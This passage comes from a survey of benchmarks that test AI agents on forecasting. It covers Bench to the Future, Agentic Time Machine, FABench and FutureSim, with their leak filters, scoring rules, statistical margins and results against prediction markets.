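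The margin also depends on the number of questions, *n*. For a 95% interval it is about 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. A margin of 0.003 on 1,810 questions implies that *s* is about 0.065. If *s* stays the same, the margins for other values of *n* are as follows.

| Questions | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.020 |
| 160 | ±0.010 |
| 1,810 | ±0.003 |
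| 7,240 | ±0.0015 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*. FutureSearch estimates that each question costs about $1, so testing one system on 7,240 questions would cost over $7,000.

A lead of 0.010 is three times the margin of error on 1,810 questions but only half the margin on 40. With 40 questions, the weaker system would come out ahead about one time in six, so FutureSearch puts little weight on comparisons from a few dozen live questions. Even BTF-3 has too few questions to confirm some gaps. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, and confirming that difference, if it is real, would take roughly a hundred times as many questions.

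The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because this calculation treats the questions as independent. In the pool for BTF-2, 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the Gaza war, and one ceasefire could affect many of them.

### The same model in different software

FutureSearch also used BTF-3 to compare harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It ran each model on the same questions with the same prompts, once in FutureSearch's harness and once in the model developer's.

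GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in OpenAI's harness, nearly as much as FutureSearch's lead over Opus 4.8, but each forecast cost about four times as much. Switching Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort to Anthropic's harness made no significant difference. A team that had tested only GPT-5.5 might have moved every model to its developer's harness and paid more for no benefit. FutureSearch attributes these harness effects to ordinary settings, such as how many turns an agent gets and whether it can run several searches at once.

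At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 scored 0.007 worse in Anthropic's harness than in FutureSearch's. The two harnesses tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days Anthropic's did worse on yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.154 against about 0.145. Anthropic's harness was ahead on 51% of questions but lost on average because its worst misses were larger. These results are less certain than the one for GPT-5.5, because their p-values are 0.04 and 0.03, and comparisons across several models, effort levels and time horizons should occasionally produce p-values like these by chance.

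### Objections to the benchmark

RetroSearch starts with a live Google search, so the order of its frozen pages can change. Wang and colleagues object that later events can push a page up the results, and that the same query can return different pages in different runs. Their own benchmark, FABench, ranks its archive without Google. FutureSearch imitates Google so that agents work much as they would on the live web, and Wang and colleagues note that it acknowledges the rankings may leak information about later events. Paired comparisons may not cancel out this leak, because an agent that searches more might benefit more from it.

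FutureSearch also has to collect the pages while each question is open, because nobody can later build an edition for a month it didn't crawl. Each new generation of models needs a new edition. FutureSearch deals with this by automating the work and continuing to add questions.

A saved collection may also lack a page the agent needs. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight runs gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. The researchers can't tell whether the evidence was missing, the agent failed to use it, or the outcome was unlikely.

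Overfitting is also a risk, because FutureSearch tests changes to its system on the same questions it uses to report its scores. Some changes will raise the benchmark score by luck, and keeping them will make the system look better without improving its forecasts. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their system's lead on BTF-2.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells forecasts from the system that tops its own leaderboard. It keeps that system's design private. The BTF-2 paper declares no competing interests, although all five authors list FutureSearch as their affiliation. Outsiders can download the questions and outcomes but must ask FutureSearch for access to RetroSearch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes the BTF-3 scores but leaves out FutureSearch's system, on the grounds that it combines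 several agent runs and is not a single model.

### Live tournaments

FutureSearch answers worries about overfitting by entering live tournaments that other organisations score. Its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's Summer 2026 tournament when FutureSearch published its account of BTF-3. By November it was second of 284, with 5,784 points to the leader's 5,803. It was also 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench. These are strong results on questions that FutureSearch did not write, so its lead on BTF-3 can't be only overfitting. But they don't show how much of that lead carries over to live questions, because the bot's rivals in the live tournaments are different systems from those in the BTF-3 comparison.

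Small samples probably explain some of the movement in FutureSearch's rankings. In Metaculus's two-week MiniBench tournaments from June to October 2026, it placed anywhere from first to 17th, although the number of entrants also grew from 111 to 407.

Metaculus's comparison of bots with professional forecasters is also small. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals answered only 99 of that season's 297 questions. According to Wilson, the professionals led the team of top bots by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth and 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025. Their lead reached 20 points in the following quarter and fell to 1.25 in spring 2026.

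The summer lead of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. That is narrow enough to rule out a gap like the one in 2025, but either side could still be several points better. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance. On the individual leaderboard, professionals took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals; a team of every bot in the tournament finished 12 points behind them.

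## Agentic Time Machine and FABench: screening the live web

Bench to the Future can cover only periods when FutureSearch was saving pages. Agentic Time Machine, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and FABench, from Raven Labs and Zhejiang University, avoid this limit by letting agents search today's web. A language model reads each search result before the agent does and withholds anything from after the forecast date. Murphy also screened search results from Brave this way, but Agentic Time Machine and FABench build their tests around the screening. The main difference between the two is that only Agentic Time Machine gives the screening model the answer to the question.

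### How Agentic Time Machine filters the web

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, gave their agents two tools. One runs a Google search and returns titles, short excerpts and any dates. The other opens a page. A language model checks the output of both tools before the agent gets it, and removes an item for either of two reasons:

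- it states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date;
- it carries a date later than the forecast date, whatever it says.

The researchers give the filter the question and the correct answer, which it needs to apply the answer rule. Kimi K2.5, chosen because it is fast and cheap, checks up to ten search results at a time, and GPT-5.2 checks the text of pages. Removed search results are left out of the list the agent sees, while a blocked page returns the message "ACCESS RESTRICTED".

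For a question dated 17 January 2026 about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, the filter dropped a result titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" under the answer rule. It dropped a post-match interview from 19 January under the date rule.

The filter checks a page's text as well as its date because old pages can have new contents. Yahoo Finance's table of past Apple share prices, for example, runs to the latest trading day. One question was what Apple's highest share price would be on 23 January 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs without the filter, and answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 in the runs with it. In one of these, the filter removed four of ten search results and two of the three pages the agent tried to open, so the agent extrapolated from the previous day's high of $251.00.

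### What the filter did to scores

Chai and colleagues tested the filter on 61 past questions from FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week. The questions resolved between January and April 2026 and ranged from picking the winner of a match to naming an exact closing price. Models give answers instead of probabilities, and the score, out of 100, weights the hardest questions most heavily. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

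| Model | No tools | Filtered web | Unfiltered web |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 |

Turning the filter on lowered the five models' scores by between 25 and 37 points. Scores fell most, by 30 to 50 points, on the hardest questions, many of which ask for a figure that anyone can now look up. They fell by 10 to 28 points on the easiest questions, where a model can do well by guessing. Even with the unfiltered web, no model scored close to 100. Some pages had disappeared or gone behind paywalls, some searches missed the right page, and agents sometimes misread or discounted what they found.

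The fall overstates the effect of leaks, because the filter also removes legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues checked 150 of the filter's decisions on search results and 150 on pages. It caught all 41 leaking pages but also blocked 14 safe ones, about a quarter of all the pages it blocked. On search results it missed 2 of 26 leaks. One was a result for a question about which film would top the US box-office chart on 19 March 2026. Google dated the result to April 2019, but the excerpt put *Hoppers*, the correct answer, at the top of the list for the weekend of 13 to 15 March.

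Chai and colleagues also compared filtered scores with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026, when nobody knew the outcomes. Across 11 runs the correlation was 0.92, which they take as evidence that the filtered test predicts real forecasting ability. But the 11 runs came from only five methods, each with a single live score. Averaging each method's runs gives a correlation of about 0.89 across five points. Among the four methods that used GPT-5.4, the correlation is only about 0.58. One of these, which ran GPT-5.4 five times and took the majority answer, ranked second of the five methods on past questions but fourth on live ones. The filtered test can probably tell a strong system from a weak one, but there is little evidence yet that it can rank similar ones.

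### When the filter has the answer

One question was whether the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published a list of predicted nominees that included *Bugonia*. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer, that the film would be nominated.

Wang and colleagues object that this makes the evidence depend on the outcome. If *Bugonia* had missed out, the article's prediction would have been wrong, and there would have been no reason to block it. An agent using such a filter therefore sees too few of the predictions that came true. In the earlier example of two analysts who predicted UK growth of 0.4% and 0.8%, a filter given the published figure of 0.4% is more likely to remove the accurate prediction, although a forecaster on 1 July could have read both.

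Chai and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a missed leak worse. A leak gives the agent the answer, while an agent wrongly denied an article only has to search a few more times. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in *The Hollywood Reporter* and elsewhere. This reasoning holds for the Oscars, which dozens of outlets cover, but not for an obscure question on which only one or two people have published a forecast.

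Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, used a filter that is given only the search result and the cutoff date, not the answer. They set the cutoff one day before each question resolved and tested four models on 300 FutureX questions, scored out of 100. The models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search and 72 to 73 with search restricted only by date. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 (1.37%) as containing later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others.

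The filter removed a great deal of useful evidence. It kept only 40% to 43% of search results, partly because its instructions were to drop any mention of a scheduled event after the cutoff, even in an old article. It also made plain mistakes, such as treating a page from September 2025 as later than April 2026. The gap of 13 to 16 points between filtered and date-limited search therefore reflects lost evidence as well as leaks.

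### FABench's archive and reviewer

Wang and colleagues released FABench in October 2026. Its 287 yes-or-no questions, including the one about UK growth, all have a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Language-model agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 come from the prediction market Polymarket. For questions about regular publications, such as growth figures and company earnings, a fixed rule sets the threshold from numbers already public on the forecast date. The median deadline is 62 days after the forecast date.

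In the standard setting, half of each list of search results is reserved for documents from a frozen archive. The archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web, saved between September 2025 and the end of June 2026. It also holds 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before 1 July. Every copy dates from before the forecast date, so it can't contain later information. The archive's ranking also uses only these documents.

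The other half of the places go to results from a live Google search with a date limit. The software fetches the current version of each page, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviews it as follows.

1. The reviewer gets the forecast date and the page's address, title, date and text. It does not get the question or the answer.
2. It strips out menus, advertisements, lists of recommended articles and live price boxes.
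3. It judges whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. If the timing is unclear, it can run two searches and read three other pages.
4. It passes the page only if the text seems to predate the forecast date. If it finds later information, or can't settle the timing, the agent gets nothing from that page.

An article from late June that predicts 0.4% growth passes this review whether or not the prediction came true. Agentic Time Machine, by contrast, lets undated text through. When asked for the closing level of the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, the agent took its answer from an undated LinkedIn post that quoted the figure for a different day.

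When agents used only the screened web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. To check its decisions, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, at low and high reasoning effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of pages. The low-effort review, which the benchmark uses, passed only 14 pages (0.5%) that the high-effort review flagged as containing later information.

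This checks consistency more than accuracy, since a model may make the same mistake at both settings. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the forecaster, the reviewer handled about 250 pages per question, so even a 0.5% error rate would let through about one leaking page per question. However, many of the 250 pages were repeats, and many leaks would be harmless. Reviewing pages also can't correct Google's ranking, which Paleka and colleagues suspect reflects later events.

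### Reading the Brier Index

FABench reports scores on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 50. The best score with both the archive and the web was GPT-6 Astra's 58.42. This is equivalent to a Brier score of (1 − 0.5842)² ≈ 0.173, which is 31% lower than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests picturing a forecaster who makes the same size of error on every question. Such a forecaster would score an index of 58.42 by giving a probability of 58.42% to every event that happens and 41.58% to every event that doesn't. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

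One index point corresponds to a change in the Brier score of about 0.008 near an index of 58 and about 0.006 near 70. The index is also not strictly proper, but this matters little in practice. In a simulation with ten independent questions, the Institute found that the forecasts with the best expected index were already very close to honest ones.

### Forecasting with and without tools

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the questions in four settings: without tools, with only the archive, with only the screened web, and with both. Each model could make up to 100 tool calls per question. The last column shows how many pages each model opened per question when it had both sources.

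| Model | No tools | Archive only | Screened web only | Both | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.33 | 57.57 | 58.33 | 58.42 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.78 | 57.24 | 58.48 | 58.02 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.51 | 56.48 | 57.59 | 57.60 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.04 | 56.48 | 57.42 | 57.48 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.39 | 56.36 | 57.81 | 57.23 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.15 | 55.77 | 56.35 | 56.18 | 2.3 |
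| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.36 | 54.88 | 55.20 | 54.69 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.31 | 50.48 | 50.92 | 51.78 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model in every setting, by an average of 3.4 points with both sources. The archive alone gave 2.7 points, about four fifths of that. Since the archive can't leak, most of the gain must come from legitimate evidence. Two further models, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, specialise in calibrated probabilities but can't search. They scored 49.0 and 50.5, about the same as always answering 0.5.

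All eight models scored higher with the screened web than with the archive, by an average of 0.9 points on the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Some of that lead could come from leaks, and some from company and regulator websites that a news archive lacks. Because the lead is small, Wang and colleagues argue that leaks can account for only a small part of the scores. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the screened web held at least as much legitimate evidence as the archive.

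Having both sources was no better than having the screened web alone. When a model's scores in the three search settings all differed, the combined setting was best 32% of the time, in the middle 36% and worst 32%. Another run with no new information would give about the same split, so the agents don't seem to have picked the better source for each question.

Models that read more pages tended to gain more from search. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between pages read and points gained was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation between accuracy without tools and points gained was only 0.24. Kimi K3 read 6.6 pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained 2.4.

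Eight models are too few to show that reading more pages causes better forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, two months later than the GPT-6 models, so it had less news to catch up on. A larger comparison suggests that the evidence a model takes from its reading matters more than how much it reads. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several dates each, using a stored archive of 18.8 million news articles. Models that recorded more new evidence improved more between their first and last forecasts of an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.49 for the number of articles opened and 0.31 for the number of searches.

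Search also improved calibration for seven of FABench's eight models, narrowing the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. But models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. With both sources, the gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their Brier Index scores were less than a point apart.

### Why clean pages helped here but not in the audit

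In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, clean pages barely improved gpt-oss-120b's forecasts. In FABench, the archive alone improved GPT-6 Astra's Brier score from about 0.209 to 0.180.

One likely reason is that the audit gave its model pages chosen in advance, while FABench's agents write their own queries and follow up on the results. Alur and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that letting the model direct its own search improved the Brier score from 0.117 to 0.114 with one search service and from 0.122 to 0.118 with another. The weakest of these four combinations did about as well as no search on ForecastBench questions.

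The choice of model probably matters less. In Forecast-Dojo, gpt-oss-120b itself improved from 0.896 to 0.699 once it could search the archive. These scores look high because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome of an event. Giving each outcome the same probability would score 0.771. About 19% of the model's forecasts with tools were unusable and were scored as equal probabilities. This explains only a small part of the improvement, which arises because the model did worse than equal probabilities without tools. The test also favours search because it includes only events that the archive covers well.

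Search doesn't always help, even in FABench. In an earlier trial with 232 questions set at 1 March 2026, two of the three models tested scored lower with access to the archive, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which fell from 54.1 to 52.6. That trial used an earlier version of the software and allowed only 20 tool calls per question, so the agents may not have been able to do much research.

### Models against Polymarket

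For 54 of the FABench questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the models with a human benchmark, the Polymarket price just under a minute before the forecast date began. They took 33 of these questions from Polymarket and matched the other 21 to markets on the same events. FABench blocks prediction-market websites, so agents couldn't look up the price.

Without tools, every model did worse than the market by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of the eight models were between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, and the best three were slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest that search closes the gap because the price already reflects what traders have read. This explanation fits a result from Alur and colleagues, who gave the market price to a model without search. Its Brier score improved from 0.116 to 0.103, about 42% of the way to the 0.085 it reached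 by searching.

But 54 questions are too few to show that any model beats the market. If the model and the market were as similar as the two systems FutureSearch compared on BTF-3, the margin of error would be about ±0.017 in Brier score, or roughly two index points. They are probably less similar, so the margin is likely to be wider. Also, 19 of the 21 matched markets had slightly different rules from the corresponding FABench questions, such as a different source for the outcome.

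Many of the markets were tiny, too. The markets behind the 33 questions had a median lifetime trading volume of about $10,400, and the smallest had $732. A price set by a few small bets is easier to match than one backed by millions of dollars. Ye and colleagues used only markets with enough trading on most days, and there the market beat all 12 models, scoring 0.498 compared with 0.546 for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

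Timing may also explain some of the difference. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of 150 markets on Kalshi, a US exchange. The models came closest to matching the market early on, when the outcome was still very uncertain, and fell much further behind near the end. Forecast-Dojo shows the same pattern. Between the first and last thirds of an event, the models' average score improved from 0.670 to 0.606 (lower is better), while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. Most FABench forecasts are made weeks or months ahead, when models seem to compete best with the market.

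### Where search helps and where it misleads

The benefit of search varied widely by subject. The table shows the average change in the Brier Index compared with no tools.

| Subject | Questions | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77 | +4.5 | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| Economy | 65 | +3.7 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Technology | 27 | +3.5 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
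| Health | 24 | +2.3 | +6.2 | +4.0 |
| Sports | 17 | +1.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Culture | 16 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +5.4 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Weather | 13 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +4.3 |

Compared with the archive, the web improved forecasts most in technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues point out that questions in these areas are often about whether a product launch, drug approval or film opening will go as planned, and the best evidence is on company, regulator and industry websites. News coverage is enough for most questions about finance and the economy. In geopolitics, search made forecasts slightly worse on average, perhaps because much of what it finds is commentary and rival predictions. Most of these groups of questions are small, and health is the only one where the difference between the web and the archive is statistically significant.

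Wang and colleagues also compared the models' average Brier score on each question with 0.25, the score from always answering 0.5. With search, the average went from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the set, it was worse than 0.25 with or without search.

Search improved the models' forecasts on a question about South Korea's central bank. Without tools, the models put the chance that it would hold interest rates again in July at 60% to 83%, because rates had been unchanged for a long time. When they searched, they found a split vote at the previous meeting, rising inflation and guidance from the governor. Every model then cut the chance of a hold to 30% or less, and the bank raised rates.

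Search worked less well on the question of whether India would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test of its crewed spacecraft, by 15 September. With the archive alone, no model put the chance above 40%. With the screened web alone, four models put it between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a possible launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later. India did not launch G1 by the deadline.

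Agents can also find the right facts and misapply them. One question asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models read that a gold Trump coin would take months to produce and lowered their forecasts to 35% or less. The Mint then released a different Trump coin, worth $1, on a faster, unannounced schedule.

Sometimes the published evidence is wrong. Models gave Disney's live-action *Moana* a 72% to 99% chance of taking more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, because industry forecasts were well above that. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. But seven of the 11 questions on which search misled the models were about finance, so these cases may not be typical of search failures.

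### Limits of the July questions

All 287 questions share one forecast date, so a single surprise that summer, such as a jump in inflation, could have affected many of the economic questions together. Each model answered each question only once per setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions, so their scores in different settings don't always cover the same questions.

The agents that wrote the questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of those on health, searched the open web after the events had happened. This affects up to 77 questions. Even if the wording of these questions doesn't reveal the answers, the agents may have chosen events that turned out to be newsworthy.

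Some answers may also be guessable because the questions resolved early. Deadlines run as late as the end of 2026, but Wang and colleagues included only questions with an outcome by mid-September. A question with a later deadline is therefore probably in the set because the event had already happened. The software that ran the GPT-6 models gave them the date of the run, which could have helped them make this inference, though there is no evidence that they did.

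Most of the models also came out after 1 July. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 have stated knowledge cutoffs before that date, but Wang and colleagues had to estimate the cutoffs for most of the others. They doubt that any model had learned the outcomes, because the best score without tools was only 55.0. About 62% of the questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 62% on every question would have scored about 51.5. A model that had learned many of the outcomes should have scored much higher than 55, but one that had learned only a few might not have.

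## FutureSim: three months of news replayed day by day

In Bench to the Future and FABench, an agent makes one forecast per question, from one date. Human forecasters often follow a question for weeks and update their forecasts as news comes in. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the same. The agents start on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and move one day at a time to the end of March 2026, reading the real news and deciding which forecasts to revise. The paper appeared in May and won the best-paper award at a forecasting workshop that summer, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Two Award-Winning Papers at ICML 2026 Workshops* (2026).

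### How the simulation runs

Each question asks for a short written answer, with no options to choose from. One was "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" The agent can see every question from the start. The questions resolve on 84 different days between 1 January and 28 March.

The evidence is a frozen corpus of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, which Common Crawl saved at the time. About 244,000 of them arrive during the simulation, or roughly 2,800 per simulated day. The agent can browse the articles as files or use a search tool that matches both keywords and meaning.

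The simulation itself has only two actions. The agent can submit a forecast for a question, which it can replace any number of times until the question resolves, or it can move to the next day. When it moves to the next day, the software does the following:

1. It adds the new day's articles.
2. It closes any question whose answer became known that day.
3. It shows the agent the correct answer and the score for its last forecast.

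An agent can learn from early mistakes, for example by lowering its confidence in February after a bad January. It also has to ration its effort, because it can't research 330 questions every day. The main runs have no limit on the number of actions. GPT 5.5, the most active agent, took around 4,000 per run, so its software had to condense the history several times to fit the context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once.

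### Keeping later news out

Each agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated process that can see only some of the computer's files. It can open article folders only up to the current simulated date, and the search tool enforces the same limit whatever end date the agent requests. The sandbox blocks the web and allows connections only to the service that runs the model. The agent can read the file of questions but not change it, and it can't see the simulation's code, the full dataset or the files from other runs.

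Goel and colleagues first tried Brave's date filter, but it let later information through, as it had for Murphy. On the simulated 30 January, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a fan-wiki page dated 9 January, whose excerpt listed the medallists from the February race. One test question asked which country the silver medallist would represent, and the excerpt gave the answer, Germany.

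The frozen corpus also avoids the ranking problem that Paleka and colleagues found in Google Search. The search tool measures similarity in meaning using a model that finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank an article higher because of something that happened in 2026.

### Scoring answers with no fixed options

An agent can name up to five possible answers to a question and give each a probability. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, which leaves room for answers the agent hasn't thought of. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, later checks whether any of these answers matches the true one. It accepts an answer that is more specific than the true one but rejects a vaguer one, so "a goalkeeper" is wrong if the true answer is a particular player.

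The score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

score = 1 − Σ(*p* − *y*)²

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the true answer if the agent left it out. For each answer, *p* is the agent's probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to answer A and 0.2 to answer B.

- If A happens, it scores 1 − (0.6 − 1)² − (0.2 − 0)² = 0.80.
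- If B happens, it scores 1 − (0.6 − 0)² − (0.2 − 1)² = 0.
- If C happens, which it didn't list, it scores 1 − 0.6² − 0.2² − (0 − 1)² = −0.40.

An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that assigns 100% probability to a wrong answer scores −1. In one forecast for the Nepal question, GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah 34%, gave four other people between 5% and 18% each, and left 23% unassigned. Shah became prime minister, so that forecast scores 0.51.

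Like the ordinary Brier score, this score is strictly proper. If the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 are right, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.40) = 0.40. This equals the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.36 + 0.04, as it does for any well-calibrated forecast. Since a sum of squares can't be negative, a well-calibrated agent should never expect to do worse than abstaining, even on very hard questions. An average below zero over many questions is a sign of overconfidence.

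Goel and colleagues tell the agents to maximise their scores over all the days a question is open, which rewards being right early. If an agent waits 10 days before forecasting on a 40-day question and then holds the forecast above until A happens, its average is 0.80 × 30/40 = 0.60. The published results mostly use two simpler measures, the average score and the accuracy of the forecasts an agent holds on a given day. Accuracy is the share of questions where the answer the agent considers most likely is correct.

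### Results by model

The main test ran each model in an existing harness for coding agents, two of them made by the model's own developer.

| Model | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Codex (OpenAI) | Best on both measures, with 24.8% accuracy at the end |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Started behind GPT 5.5 but improved substantially |
| GLM 5.1 | Claude Code | Started ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro but lost ground to it |
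| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | Improved enough to close the gap on GLM 5.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | OpenCode | Its score fell as it grew more confident in its existing forecasts |

An accuracy of 25% is better than it sounds, since blind guessing would get almost nothing right without a list of options. Several agents scored below zero, which is more worrying because they were told that abstaining scores zero and would have done better by making no forecasts.

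Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this. Suppose an agent names one answer per question, always with the same confidence, and is right a quarter of the time. It would average 0.06 at 25% confidence, 0 at 50% and −0.14 at 70%. Its average would fall below zero only if its confidence were more than twice its accuracy.

The agents tended to get the same questions right. Goel and colleagues ran the top four models in their own harness and compared their final answers. All four were right on 33 questions and wrong on 229. Their average accuracy was 19%, and always picking the best of the four answers would raise it to only 31%.

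The harness shows the agent how much of its context window is left, organises its notes, and makes it update them before moving to the next day. These changes improved results across the agents. The models with downloadable weights also needed extra prompting to keep working, because in early runs they skipped from one day to the next. But more activity didn't guarantee better forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar number of actions.

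Some questions matched markets on Polymarket, which allows a rough comparison with human traders. GPT 5.5's forecasts often moved with the market price, and at times they were ahead of the crowd on the Super Bowl winner, a market with about $700 million in trades. It did much worse on a Grammy award and a UK local election. These are selected examples, so they don't show how GPT 5.5 compares with the market overall.

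### New articles and repeated searches

Goel and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time to see how much each part mattered. They ran these search tests with GPT 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal simulation | 24.8% | Above zero |
| No new articles after the first day | 17.9% | Below zero |
| Each question researched afresh, one day before it resolves | 31.2% | About the same as the normal simulation |
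| One search per question, one day before it resolves | About half of 31.2% | Far below zero |

Without new articles, the agent got about 59 questions right instead of 82. It still revised its forecasts as the days passed, growing more confident each time, which pushed its average score below zero. So the normal run's advantage comes from reading the news, and an agent that keeps reconsidering the same evidence can make its forecasts worse.

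The models in Forecast-Dojo also depended on news, since their forecasts improved over the course of an event only when they could search. But Ye and colleagues favoured dates when the market price had moved or many articles had appeared, so the improvement may be smaller on an ordinary day.

The last row of the table shows a test of whether an agent needs to search more than once. The agent got only the articles that matched the question's title, and it was half as accurate as when it chose its own searches over the same news. Judging by these approximate figures, it also did slightly worse than the agent whose news stopped in December. A question's title is often a poor search query. For the Nepal question, an agent might first need to learn which parties are standing, then who leads them, and then how each is polling.

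GPT 5.5's accuracy and average score also rose with its reasoning effort up to the second-highest of five settings, then levelled off. With reasoning turned off, its average score was far below zero, although its accuracy fell less. Goel and colleagues noticed that models spend much of their reasoning choosing probabilities, which may be why calibration is so much worse without it.

### Revising an old forecast

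When GPT 5.5 researched each question from scratch on the day before it resolved, it got 103 questions right, 21 more than in the normal simulation. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent updates its forecasts inefficiently, because it had the same articles in the simulation and could have revised them all up to that day.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison changes several things at once. The fresh forecaster had no earlier answer to stick to. It also had a separate prompt for each question, while the agent in the simulation had to divide its attention among all the open questions. The agent may have understood some of the 21 questions well in January but never checked them again. The average score also barely improved, because the fresh forecaster named the right answer more often but distributed its probabilities badly.

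Another experiment tested more directly how well agents update their forecasts. Every agent started with Qwen3.6 Plus's poor initial forecasts and had three months to improve them. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved. None raised its average score to zero, even though the agents could see their negative scores as questions resolved. The stronger models had scored above zero when they started with their own forecasts.

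Goel and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting estimate. But the prompt in their harness, which the experiment used, probably contributed. It includes the line "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence." This is sensible advice for an agent with good forecasts, but an agent that inherited poor ones and followed it would leave them unchanged until relevant news appeared. Agents also had little time to correct their forecasts on the 122 questions that resolved in January, and the scores on those questions stayed in the average until the end.

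On the 46 questions where every agent revised its forecast at least once, accuracy and scores rose much faster, and the agents ranked in the same order. This fits the idea that the agents can revise their forecasts reasonably well when they do so, though these questions probably also had the clearest news.

Agents can also move towards one another's forecasts. In a small trial, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 answered the same questions, and each could see the group's average forecast from the day before. Their forecasts converged over time, while those of copies running alone diverged. The group converged even though the scoring rewarded each agent for beating the others, which an agent can't do by matching their forecasts.

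### Does keeping notes help?

Goel and colleagues' harness clears the conversation after each simulated day, so an agent keeps only the reasoning it has written down. The agent can save notes on individual questions and a separate list of general lessons, such as a reminder that it has been overconfident about elections. When Goel and colleagues removed the ability to save notes, all three models they tested did worse.

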